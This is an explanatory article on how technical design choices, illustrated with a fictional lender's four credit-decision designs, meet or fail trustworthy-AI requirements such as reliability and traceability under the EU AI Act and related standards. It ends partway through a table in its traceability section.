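# How technical design choices meet or fail requirements for trustworthy AI

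## What the frameworks require and how a requirement becomes a test

"Trustworthy AI" is the usual name in policy and engineering for AI systems that people have good reason to rely on. Since the late 2010s, governments, expert groups and standards bodies have published frameworks that list the properties such a system must have. Four of these requirements directly affect how engineers build it. Reliability means that the system performs as required, without failure, over a stated period or number of uses and under stated conditions. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records how people made the system and how it produced an output. Explainability is the ability to give a particular person the reasons for an output in a form that person can use. Accessibility means that people with the widest range of abilities, including disabled people, can use the system.

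The frameworks don't specify how to build a system with these properties or how an outsider could check for them. Someone has to operationalise each requirement, that is, turn it into something to build and test. How hard the test is to pass then depends largely on the technical design. For example, a bank that applies three written rules to every loan application can explain a refusal by printing the rule that led to it, which a bank that uses a large neural network can't do.

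### The seven requirements of 2019

The best-known European list of requirements is in the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), from the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. The guidelines call for AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, and break this down into seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

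This list puts reliability under technical robustness and safety, along with accuracy and reproducibility. Reproducibility means that repeating a run under the same conditions gives the same result, or one within stated limits. Transparency covers traceability and explainability. An explanation has to suit the stakeholder concerned, so one that satisfies a bank's auditor may not suit a loan applicant. Accessibility comes under diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, where engineers can easily miss it because the usual fairness tests compare error rates between groups of people and don't check whether a blind applicant can fill in the form.

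In July 2020 the expert group added the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a checklist that turns the seven requirements into questions for developers and the organisations that use their systems. Volunteers had tried out a first version in the second half of 2019. ALTAI is a self-assessment, so the people who built or bought the system answer the questions.

The closest American counterpart is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released as version 1.0 in January 2023. NIST also lists seven characteristics but groups them differently. "Valid and reliable" is the base for all the others, "explainable and interpretable" is one characteristic, and "accountable and transparent" is another. NIST mentions accessibility only under fairness, where it notes that a system with balanced predictions across demographic groups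 can still shut out disabled people. The framework organises the work into four functions (govern, map, measure, manage). Like the European guidelines, it sets no pass mark, and it leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate.

### From guidelines to law

The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, made much of the 2019 list binding for high-risk systems, which face its strictest design duties. These include systems that score the creditworthiness of individuals. The duties for high-risk systems were to start on 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed them. The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council its decision on 29 June, according to the text published by the Council of the European Union (2026). Parliament voted 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The amendment is dated 8 July and appeared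 in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline.

Under this amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the high-risk duties apply to the uses that the Act lists by name, such as credit scoring, from 2 December 2027. They apply to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. A system in service before the relevant date is subject to the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

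This exemption favors designs that rarely change. A private lender that leaves a simple score unchanged could use it for years outside the Act's design duties. A lender whose system depends on a language model that the supplier replaces twice a year will find it harder to argue that nothing significant has changed. The exemption also gives lenders a reason to freeze a model, which may not make it more reliable if the applicants or the economy change.

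Legislators justified the delay by saying that neither the national authorities nor the technical standards were ready. The standards matter because of the presumption of conformity. Authorities presume that a provider who follows a harmonised standard complies with the legal requirements it covers. A harmonised standard is a European standard whose reference the Commission has published in the Official Journal. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes the effect as a shift in the burden of evidence. The provider must still comply, but it can show this with a shared method that others have already vetted. Without a harmonised standard, each provider has to devise its own way of proving compliance, and each assessor has to judge proofs that no one can compare.

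The Commission requests such a standard from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee drafts the text. In the draft, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation. An annex maps the clauses to the legal provisions they support, and independent consultants examine that mapping. National standards bodies then vote, and the Commission reviews the standard before citing it.

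Standards for the AI Act have come slowly. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, records a request for standards in May 2023 and missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, EN 18286, sets out a quality management system for organisations that provide AI systems (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). Digital Policy Alert (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. A week later, European Parliament Research still counted it as the only harmonised standard under the Act, with the rest in development. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, the kind that language-model agents run on.

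EN 18286 gives a provider a recognised way to organise its work. It applies to every sector, so it cannot specify, for example, how often a credit score may be wrong.

### One lender, four designs

A fictional lender that offers personal loans of up to 20,000 euros makes the differences between designs easier to see. For every applicant, it knows what share of net income would go to debt payments, including the new loan, how many payments the applicant missed in the past two years, and how long they have held their current job.

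An explicit model contains knowledge that people wrote down as rules, formulas or logical statements. The lender could use three hand-written rules to refuse applicants whose debt payments exceed 40% of their income, who missed two or more payments, or who have been in their job for less than six months. All other applicants get the loan.

A learned model is one whose parameters an algorithm fitted to data. The lender could fit a short points score to its past loans:

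| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Debt payments as a share of income | under 20%: 30; 20% to 35%: 20; above 35%: 5 |
| Missed payments in two years | none: 35; one: 15; two or more: 0 |
| Time in current job | five years or more: 25; one to five years: 15; under one year: 5 |

The maximum is 90 points, and the lender approves at 55.

Both the rules and the points score are interpretable models, meaning that a person can follow the actual computation from input to output. "Interpretable" is easy to confuse with "explicit", but a model can be one without the other. The points were derived from data, yet anyone can add them up. 20,000 rules that staff wrote over two decades are explicit, but it may be that no one can follow how they interact.

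A model is opaque if its computation is too complex for people to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. Publishing a model ends the secrecy but doesn't make its computation easier to follow. The points score above would be opaque to applicants if the lender refused to disclose it, though not to the lender's own staff. The lender's large predictor is opaque because it is complex. It reads 300 inputs, including spending patterns from the applicant's bank account, adds up the outputs of 800 decision trees and returns a probability of default. The lender approves applicants whose probability is below 8%. A patient person could follow any one of the trees, but not what all 800 do together. It is disputed whether the lender gains accuracy by accepting this opacity.

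Finally, the lender could give the file to a language-model agent, a large language model that can operate other software. The agent reads the form, the bank statements and the applicant's covering letter, queries a credit register, and writes a decision with reasons. It is opaque because it is complex and, if an outside company supplies the model, usually also because that company keeps the details secret. Its decision on the same file can also change from one run to the next.

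Three fictional applicants show how far the designs can diverge:

| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly debt payments and income, euros | 750 of 2,500 (30%) | 1,344 of 3,200 (42%) | 285 of 1,900 (15%) |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Time in job | 3 years | 8 years | 4 months |
| Hand-written rules | approve | refuse | refuse |
| Points score | 50, refuse | 65, approve | 70, approve |
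| Opaque predictor | 9.1%, refuse | 6.0%, approve | 11.5%, refuse |
| Agent, ten runs | 7 approvals | 10 approvals | 2 approvals |

Carla is blind and uses a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud. None of the models takes this as an input, but it affects whether she can apply and whether she can read the answer.

Each applicant is approved by at least one design and rejected by another. The table can't show which design is right, because that depends on who would repay, and the lender never learns this about the people it refused.

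### From a requirement to a test

Turning a requirement into a test takes four decisions: which property to look for, how to measure it, what value is good enough, and what evidence to keep. For example, the lender can't test its agent against the requirement "the system shall be reliable", because the requirement doesn't say what to observe. It can test a narrower property, which is whether the agent makes the same decision every time it gets the same application. To measure this, the lender runs 1,000 past applications through the agent ten times each and counts how many get the same decision all ten times. It might set the threshold at 990. It keeps the applications, the model version, the settings and every output as evidence, so that someone else can repeat the count. Ben's application passes. Ana's fails because the agent approved it seven times and refused it three times, and Carla's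 also fails.

The same four decisions work for the other requirements. The thresholds below are examples, with no legal standing:

| Requirement | Property | Measure | Threshold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Same application, same decision | Applications, of 1,000, on which ten runs agree | 990 | Applications, outputs, model version, settings |
| Traceability | An auditor can rebuild a past decision from the records | Decisions the auditor rebuilds, of 200 drawn at random | 200 | Logs, archived model, audit notes |
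| Explainability | A refused applicant can tell what counted against them | Applicants, of 100, who name the deciding factor after reading the letter | 90 | Letters, answers, the model's computation in each case |
| Accessibility | A screen-reader user can apply without help | Such users, of 20, who finish the form and understand the decision | 20 | Session records, list of barriers |

Each step from requirement to test loses part of the requirement. The written rules, the points score and the opaque predictor all pass the reliability test in this table because they return the same output for the same input. A program that refuses everybody would pass too. It would also be easy to trace, and its explanation ("we refuse everyone") would be true. A consistency test therefore needs to be paired with a test of whether the decisions are right.

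Checking only a sample can also miss failures. Even if 1.5% of the lender's decisions could not be reconstructed, an auditor could still reconstruct all 200 in a random sample about 5% of the time, because 0.985^200 is roughly 0.05. A lender with 100,000 decisions a year could therefore pass the audit perfectly with about 1,500 untraceable decisions.

In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues describe a certification scheme that covers the whole chain from requirement to test, which they developed with the certification company CertX. They analysed 38 standards, laws and guidance documents to derive objectives. They then gave each objective means of compliance, which are processes the developer must run, documents it must keep, or technical methods it must apply. They found that regulations and standards do not make clear which methods and metrics an assessor should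 use, so they selected 95 methods themselves. The scheme has 36 objectives with 105 means of compliance for reliability, and 29 objectives with 53 means of compliance for transparency.

One of their objectives is for the applicant for certification to define performance metrics. To meet it, the applicant chooses suitable metrics for each task, justifies that choice, and states the performance it expects on its training, validation and test data. Because the applicant sets its own target, a lender could meet this objective with a poor model by expecting little of it, unless the certifier objects.

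Another objective concerns explanations, and how developers meet it depends on the model's design. For a decision tree, the developer lists the branches that led to the decision. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, the developer names the inputs with the largest weights. This second method can mislead, because an input with a large weight hardly moves the score of an applicant whose value for that input is average. The list may therefore name a factor that played little or no part in the applicant's refusal.

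### Why AI is hard to test in a standard way

A standard rests on the assumption that independent parties can apply the same method and get consistent results. Bisconti and Galisai give several reasons why AI undermines this assumption, and all of them would apply to the lender.

Many systems produce random variation. Engineers can suppress it by fixing the seed (the number that starts the random number generator), the hardware and the software versions. Ana would then get the same answer ten times out of ten in the laboratory, but she might not in production, where loads change and the system runs across many machines.

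Behaviour also depends on data the provider often does not control, such as the records in a credit register. A standard that ignored data would miss a main source of failure, but requiring full control over all of it would block legitimate products. Bisconti and Galisai want the amount of evidence to rise with the risk. Evaluation methods are also immature. A small change in the kind of cases can cause a large drop in performance, so an assessor can infer little from a single score about how a system will perform on next year's applicants.

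Thresholds differ by sector. A miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be too high for medical diagnosis. Thresholds also depend on the safeguards around the model. An inconsistent agent does less harm if a loan officer rereads every refusal than if its letter goes straight to Ana.

They account for randomness by defining reproducibility as the stability of measured properties under controlled variation, rather than as identical outputs. The tester fixes seeds and versions, takes a baseline, then varies conditions in ways that resemble production and measures again, with confidence intervals. Suppose the lender's agent reaches the same decision in repeated runs on 985 of 1,000 applications at baseline, and on 940 after the testers shuffle the pages of the bank statements. The testers would check whether this drop of 4.5 percentage points is within the limit, but the wording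 of the letters could differ each time. Providers would also supply a packaged test environment so that an outside laboratory could rerun the tests.

The paper proposes setting thresholds in two layers. General standards would define families of tests, such as tests of calibration, which is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Sector profiles would then set the numbers. A banking profile could cap the gap between predicted and actual default rates, and a clinical profile could use the same test with a different cap. This is sensible engineering, but it leaves sectors to make the hardest decision, which is where to set the thresholds, and doesn't make that decision easier. The paper also doesn't report the evidence the scheme most needs, a trial in which two laboratories ran the same test on the same system and compared their results.

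The AI Act also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", so someone has to judge when an updated system has become a different one. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, imagines a hospital triage system that the provider retrains every night during an outbreak, adding new fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. Accuracy holds steady and the provider insists that the system is the same, but many of the clinicians disagree. Ferrario's criterion is that a system stays the same only while it keeps its function, the set of requirements that defines its proper working, and the degree to which it meets them. The retrained triage system does not meet this criterion unless its documentation described the changes in advance.

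Taken literally, the criterion is too strict, because any retraining slightly changes some measured value. It becomes usable if the provider fixes a tolerance before the update. Bisconti and Galisai ask for something close to this, a documented decision rule on re-evaluation. Ferrario also asks providers to state a system's purpose in terms that someone can test. For example, a provider would need to replace "assesses creditworthiness" with "estimates the probability that an applicant for a personal loan of up to 20,000 euros misses three payments within two years".

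### Assurance cases

For many AI systems, nobody can explain the mechanism well enough for engineers to accept the explanation as proof of safety. Bisconti and Galisai therefore want providers to build an assurance case, a structured argument that links claims about a system to the tests and records that support them. Safety engineers have long written such arguments for railways and nuclear plants.

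The lender's case for its agent might start from the claim that the agent decides consistently enough to work without a second reader. Three other claims support this one. The test report is evidence that the agent gave the same decision ten times on at least 990 of 1,000 test applications. A comparison with last quarter's applications is evidence that the test applications resemble those arriving now. The version log is evidence that the agent in service is the one the testers examined. The case also covers the residual risk, here the applications on which the agent's decisions still vary, and what the lender does about them.

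With a case, unlike a pile of test reports, an assessor can challenge the links between the evidence and the main claim. If the lender has started lending to students since it chose the test applications, the claim that the test applications resemble current ones fails, and so does the main claim, even though every figure in the test report is still correct. Bisconti and Galisai therefore want the provider to revise the case whenever it retrains the model, changes the data or meets new operating conditions.

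The design determines how long the argument has to be. The lender's hand-written rules contain three true-or-false conditions, which makes eight combinations. An assessor can quickly check all eight and establish what the rules will do without statistics, though not whether the rules are good. The agent reads free text, so no one can list all its possible inputs, and the argument has to rest on samples and on the claim that they are representative.

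### Passing without the property

Critics of checklists and process standards object that a provider can satisfy them with a system that lacks the property they are meant to secure. This objection applies to ALTAI, since a company can answer every question favourably about a system that no outsider has tested. It also applies to quality management requirements, since a company can run an exemplary quality management system and still ship a credit-scoring system that rejects the wrong applicants.

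Assurance cases can also fail. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers behind the loss, and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe.

Defenders of process standards can answer that a test describes a system only on the day it is run. Models, data and users change afterwards, and only a process ensures that someone notices and tests again. Bisconti and Galisai add that a good standard goes beyond procedure by requiring the provider to trace each hazard to a control and each control to a check, with a report that an outsider can verify.

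That answer works where the chain ends in a measurement and where someone other than the provider has a say in the threshold. European law does not yet guarantee either through its standards, because the only harmonised standard available in October 2026 concerns management. Who should have that say is also contested. A non-governmental organisation complained that private bodies were writing standards that have far-reaching legal effects, and were doing so with too little openness. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration by the Commission, which reviews the standards before approving them. It did encourage the Commission to push the standards bodies towards more transparent procedures. Until a banking profile or something like it exists, a lender whose agent gives consistent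 answers on 990 out of 1,000 applications can call the agent reliable largely because the lender chose 990 as the threshold.

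## Reliability: working as required, again and again

A threshold of 990 consistent applications out of 1,000 covers only part of reliability. A full requirement also specifies the required performance, the period or number of uses, and the conditions. For example, the lender might require its agent to apply the lending policy correctly to 10,000 applications submitted through online forms. An agent that meets this requirement could still fail on scanned paper forms, but those failures would not make it unreliable unless the lender added scans to the stated conditions.

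### Accuracy, robustness, reproducibility and calibration

People often use these four words as synonyms for reliability or for each other. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) treats robustness and accuracy as one requirement, covering both a model's performance and its ability to function in unexpected circumstances. The lender needs to distinguish the properties because a system can have one and lack another, and each failure has a different remedy.

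Accuracy is the share of cases in a given set that a system gets right. Suppose two agents each decide 90% of the test files correctly. One always misjudges the same files, all from self-employed applicants, so the lender can send such files to a loan officer. The other misjudges a different tenth of the files each time, so the lender can't predict which ones need review. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy alone doesn't show this difference.

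Robustness means maintaining performance when inputs or conditions change. The opaque predictor might be accurate all year and then become less accurate because a large bank changes how it labels salary payments in its statements. The three hand-written rules don't use those labels, so the change would not affect their accuracy.

A system can be reproducible and wrong. If a programmer swaps two rows of the points table, every rerun returns the same wrong score.

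Calibration, the match between stated confidence and results, isn't enough to make a model useful. Suppose 6% of borrowers default. A model that gives every applicant a 6% risk is perfectly calibrated, but it can't tell risky applicants from safe ones. Another model might rank all applicants correctly and double every probability. Its ranking is useful, but a lender that rejects applicants whose predicted risk is above 8% would turn away everyone whose real risk is above 4%.

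### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act covers these properties in Article 15, which doesn't use the word "reliability". According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics behind them. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for which the provider may use backups or fail-safe plans. It must also resist outsiders who try to alter its behaviour, for example by tampering with the training data. Nolte, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, reads both robustness and cybersecurity as resilience against disruptions of performance, and distinguishes them by whether the cause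 is an accident or fault (robustness) or an attack (cybersecurity).

Developers of systems that continue to learn in use must also eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This requirement would affect a lender that retrained its predictor every month, because the lender only learns whether the people it approved repay. If the predictor wrongly refuses people in new jobs, the lender collects no data that could correct the mistake.

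### What counts as appropriate accuracy

Article 15 doesn't specify how accurate a system must be. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, argue that a provider can't settle this by measurement alone, because each step of measuring accuracy involves a judgement about which errors matter. They also note that "accuracy" has a broader meaning in the Act than in statistics. When the Commission requested standards, it defined the term as the system's capability to perform the task it was designed for.

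Their example is an app for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, with an advertised accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app which always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well.

Loans have the same problem in a milder form. Suppose 60 of 1,000 past borrowers defaulted. Approving everyone would have been 94% accurate. A predictor that flags 45 of the 60 defaulters, but also 141 of the 940 people who repaid, is only 84.4% accurate. Its recall (the share of defaulters it flags) is 75%, and its precision (the share of flagged people who defaulted) is 24%. But if a default costs the lender 6,000 euros and a lost good customer costs 500, the predictor is much better for the lender despite its lower accuracy, because using it costs 160,500 euros and approving everyone costs 360,000.

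But those are the lender's costs, and a person who would have repaid may value the refused loan at far more than 500 euros. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that weighing two kinds of error at a fixed ratio assumes their harms are comparable, which is controversial when one of them is a death. Combined metrics make such judgements harder to see. The F-score, for example, merges precision and recall into one number, and an auditor can't easily work out from it how each was weighted. Reporting the two separately is more transparent, though the provider must then set a threshold for each.

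The choice of test data matters as much. The people in the test set have to resemble those the lender will use the system on, and the AI Act's documentation rules require accuracy figures for specific groups as well as overall. Accuracy is hard to measure for small groups. If 100 of 2,000 test loans went to people under 25 and 6% of those borrowers defaulted, the group contains six defaulters, and missing one more lowers recall for the group by about 17 percentage points. There may be only one defaulter, or none, among young women on temporary contracts.

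Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe bootstrapping as the usual way to show this uncertainty. The tester draws many new test sets at random from the existing one and reports how much the score varies between them. Bootstrapping can't make up for people missing from the data, such as the applicants the lender refused.

The provider must also decide what score is good enough. If it uses human performance as the standard, it must decide whether the model should match the average loan officer or the best one. The required score also depends on the model's role. In the melanoma case, a system that replaces check-ups by dermatologists would have to outperform them, while one that supplements visits to a general practitioner could be useful with a lower score.

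Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect European standards to prescribe procedures and documents and to leave these judgements to providers. They expected a joint standard on accuracy and robustness, which has since become two projects. The German standards institute, DIN, dates the start of the accuracy project to 4 August 2026 on its project page *AI trustworthiness framework*, and gives the same date for the robustness project. That is less than 16 months before the duties begin to apply to credit scoring.

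### How many trials a claim needs

Reliability falls quickly as the number of steps in a task grows. Suppose an agent takes eight steps to process a loan, from reading the form to writing the letter, and gets each one right 90% of the time. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance that it gets all eight right is 0.9^8, or about 43%. To process 90% of loans without any errors, it would need to get each step right about 98.7% of the time. Errors often occur together, because a badly scanned form can spoil several steps at once, so the chance of getting all eight right may be higher than 43%.

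Two agents with the same average success rate can differ in how consistently they repeat a task. An agent that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest has a 90% chance of succeeding eight times in a row on a randomly chosen task, while an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a 43% chance. Researchers call the chance of succeeding in all of k attempts pass^k. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance of succeeding in at least one of k attempts. Pass@k suits a programmer who can discard failed attempts, but not an applicant who gets one decision.

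Detecting rare failures requires large samples. If a system fails at rate p, the chance that it completes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. With a failure rate of 1% and 300 trials, this is 0.99^300, or about 0.05. A lender that sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit after n trials without a failure is about 3/n, so showing that a system fails at most once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the required number of trials rises to about 47,000.

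The trials must also be independent and drawn from the conditions of use. Running 300 files 100 times each doesn't produce 30,000 independent trials, because the repeats can't reveal failures on kinds of files missing from the 300.

### Calibration error and conformal prediction

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts predictions into bins by their stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average prediction and what happened, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

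ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |actual rate in bin b − average prediction in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b and N is the total. For the lender's predictor, the calculation on the 1,000 past loans might look like this:

| Predicted risk of default | Loans | Average prediction | Actual defaults | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 4% | 500 | 2% | 15 (3%) | 1 point |
| 4% to 8% | 300 | 6% | 18 (6%) | 0 |
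| Over 8% | 200 | 18.5% | 27 (13.5%) | 5 points |

The error is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.5 percentage points. The middle bin adds nothing to this total, but it might contain 150 people with a predicted risk of 5%, of whom 4 defaulted, and 150 with a predicted risk of 7%, of whom 14 defaulted. The second group has a default rate of 9.3%, above the lender's limit of 8%, yet the lender approves all of them. Narrower bins would reveal the problem. This supports Bisconti and Galisai's proposal that standards could require providers to report the bins and the method along with the result.

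Calibration needs to be measured alongside discrimination, because the model that gives everyone 6% has no calibration error. Discrimination is often measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter received a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen person who repaid. The constant model does no better on this measure than random guessing.

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty by replacing a model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate. It works with any model. If the lender wants a rate of 90%, it takes 999 past loans that were not used to train the model. For each loan, it calculates an error score, which is one minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. It then finds the 900th smallest score. For a new applicant, it keeps every outcome ("repays" or "defaults") whose error score would not exceed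 that value. If both outcomes stay in the set, the prediction is inconclusive, and the lender can send the file to a loan officer.

The set then contains the true outcome with a probability of at least 90%, even if the predictor is poor, but a poor predictor produces more sets that contain both answers. The guarantee assumes that the new case and the 999 old ones were equally likely to come in any order, a property called exchangeability. The new applicant's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. With n old cases and an accepted error rate α, the lender uses the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

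In lending, this assumption is doubtful. The 999 old cases are people the lender approved, while the new applicants include people it would once have refused, and a recession changes everyone's chances of repaying. The guarantee also holds only on average over all applicants. Because 94% of borrowers repay, a method that always predicted "repays" would reach 90% coverage and miss every defaulter. The lender can avoid this by calibrating separately on people who repaid and people who defaulted, but it would have only about 60 defaults among its 999 loans to calibrate on.

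### Why a language model gives different answers to the same question

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so Ana's file should produce the same letter every time, but in practice it often doesn't.

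The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 disappears in rounding. Subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports that the same matrix multiplication, run 1,000 times on one graphics processor, gave identical results each time. The paper rejects, for language models, many engineers' assumption that the order varied because graphics processors run calculations in parallel and the parts finish unpredictably.

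A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The software splits long sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of addition and therefore the last digits of the results. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the model's text then follows from a different word. Ana's result could therefore depend on how many other people were using the server when she applied.

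The lab tested this by asking Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The fix is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. After this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. The software runs more slowly, because it can no longer choose the fastest way of splitting each sum. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with a first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%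 for a later version in SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. LMSYS recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

A lender that runs its own model can accept this drawback, but one that rents a model depends on what its supplier offers. Deterministic software would let the lender rerun Ana's file and get the same decision, which helps in a dispute, but it wouldn't improve the decision. The agent approved her in seven runs out of ten, so her case is close. Adding numbers in a fixed order would settle it the same way each time, though rewording a sentence in her covering letter might still reverse the decision.

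### Measuring the reliability of agents

Rabanser and colleagues tested for this kind of fragility. They divided an agent's reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and used twelve measures to assess them. They drew on aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing, where engineers certify more than average performance. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

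The agents worked on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the tasks used here involve changing bookings and issuing refunds for an airline. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model had that setting. The researchers also reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed data formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded.

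Outcome consistency on each task was calculated as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate. An agent that succeeds in all five attempts scores 1, and so does one that always fails. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Robustness was calculated as accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy.

Over 24 months of releases, agents' accuracy rose substantially but their overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. Most coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but many did worse when the instruction was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

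Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination did not improve on GAIA, and in some of the newest models it got worse. An agent's confidence can match its overall success rate without showing which of its answers are wrong. A lender that wants to send only doubtful files to a loan officer needs to tell these answers apart from the correct ones. The newest models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where the most common violation in all models was a wrong charge or refund.

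The consistency measure may make progress look slower than it was. If an agent used to fail a task every time and now succeeds in three attempts out of five, its consistency score for that task drops from 1 to 0.04, even though it has become more capable. Part of the flat trend could therefore come from agents that now sometimes succeed at tasks they always used to fail. The finding matters whatever the cause, because a user who gets one attempt still can't rely on the agent to complete those tasks.

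The samples are also small for judging rare harm. Each model made 130 basic attempts on τ-bench. Even if these had been independent, a model with no serious violations could still have had a true violation rate of about 2%. Rabanser and colleagues used only one agent program per set of tasks and relied on a language model, which can make mistakes, to judge violations. They see their measures as a supplement to human oversight and monitoring, and recommend stricter requirements for agents that act without human review.

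### Proof and sampling in the four loan designs

Testers can only sample an agent's behaviour, but they can check all eight cases of the hand-written rules and all 27 (3 × 3 × 3) combinations in the points score, 12 of which reach the required 55 points. Checking every combination shows that an applicant with two or more missed payments gets a loan only if debt payments take less than 20% of their income and they have been in their job for at least five years. The lender may not have intended this, but it can find out before any such person applies.

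The list also exposes a flaw in the table. An applicant with exactly five years in the job fits both "one to five years" and "five years or more". If that applicant has missed one payment and spends 25% of income on debt payments, the score is either 50 or 60, depending on how the programmer read the table. A random sample of past applications could easily include no such applicant.

A small decision tree allows the same check, one branch at a time. The opaque predictor adds up the outputs of 800 trees, and although each tree is easy to check, their combinations are too numerous to list. Specialised software can sometimes settle a specific question about such a model, but the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. The lender can avoid this problem by using a training method that guarantees the required property. If the method ensures that an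 extra missed payment never lowers the predicted risk in any single tree, it can't lower the sum either. This proves one important property of the model, even though nobody can follow its whole computation.

Verification software can also prove properties of neural networks, for example that no change of less than 1% in an applicant's figures would alter a decision, but the computation required can grow steeply with the size of the network. The agent poses a further problem, because a proof needs an exact statement of what must hold, and nobody has exactly defined what it means to read a covering letter correctly.

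| Claim | Hand-written rules | Points score | Opaque predictor | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extra missed payment never helps an applicant | Proof, 8 cases | Proof, 27 cases | Proof if built into the training | Sampling |
| Rewording the covering letter never changes the decision | Proof, the rules don't read it | Proof, the score doesn't read it | Proof, the predictor doesn't read it | Sampling |
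| Fewer than 6% of approved borrowers default | Sampling | Sampling | Sampling | Sampling |

The last row is the same for every design because it concerns what borrowers will do, which no analysis of a program can establish. This claim also takes the longest to test. The lender can check its agent's consistency overnight, but if it defines default as three missed payments within two years, it must wait two years for full results. By then, a supplier that replaces the model twice a year will have replaced it four times. The lender can run each new version on old applications whose outcomes it already knows, but this only shows how the version would have done with people who borrowed at least two years ago.

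## Traceability: reconstructing how a system and its outputs came about

A supplier that replaces its model twice a year also makes old decisions harder to investigate. If Ana complains a year after the lender refused her loan, the model that assessed her may be gone, leaving the lender with only the records it kept. Under the 2019 European guidelines, developers should document the data, how people collected and labelled it, the algorithms and the decisions as thoroughly as possible, according to the summary by Long, Liu and colleagues in *Explainable AI* (2025).

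### Four different records

Engineers use the word "traceability" for at least four kinds of record:

| Record | What it connects | What it could establish about Ana's refusal |
|---|---|---|
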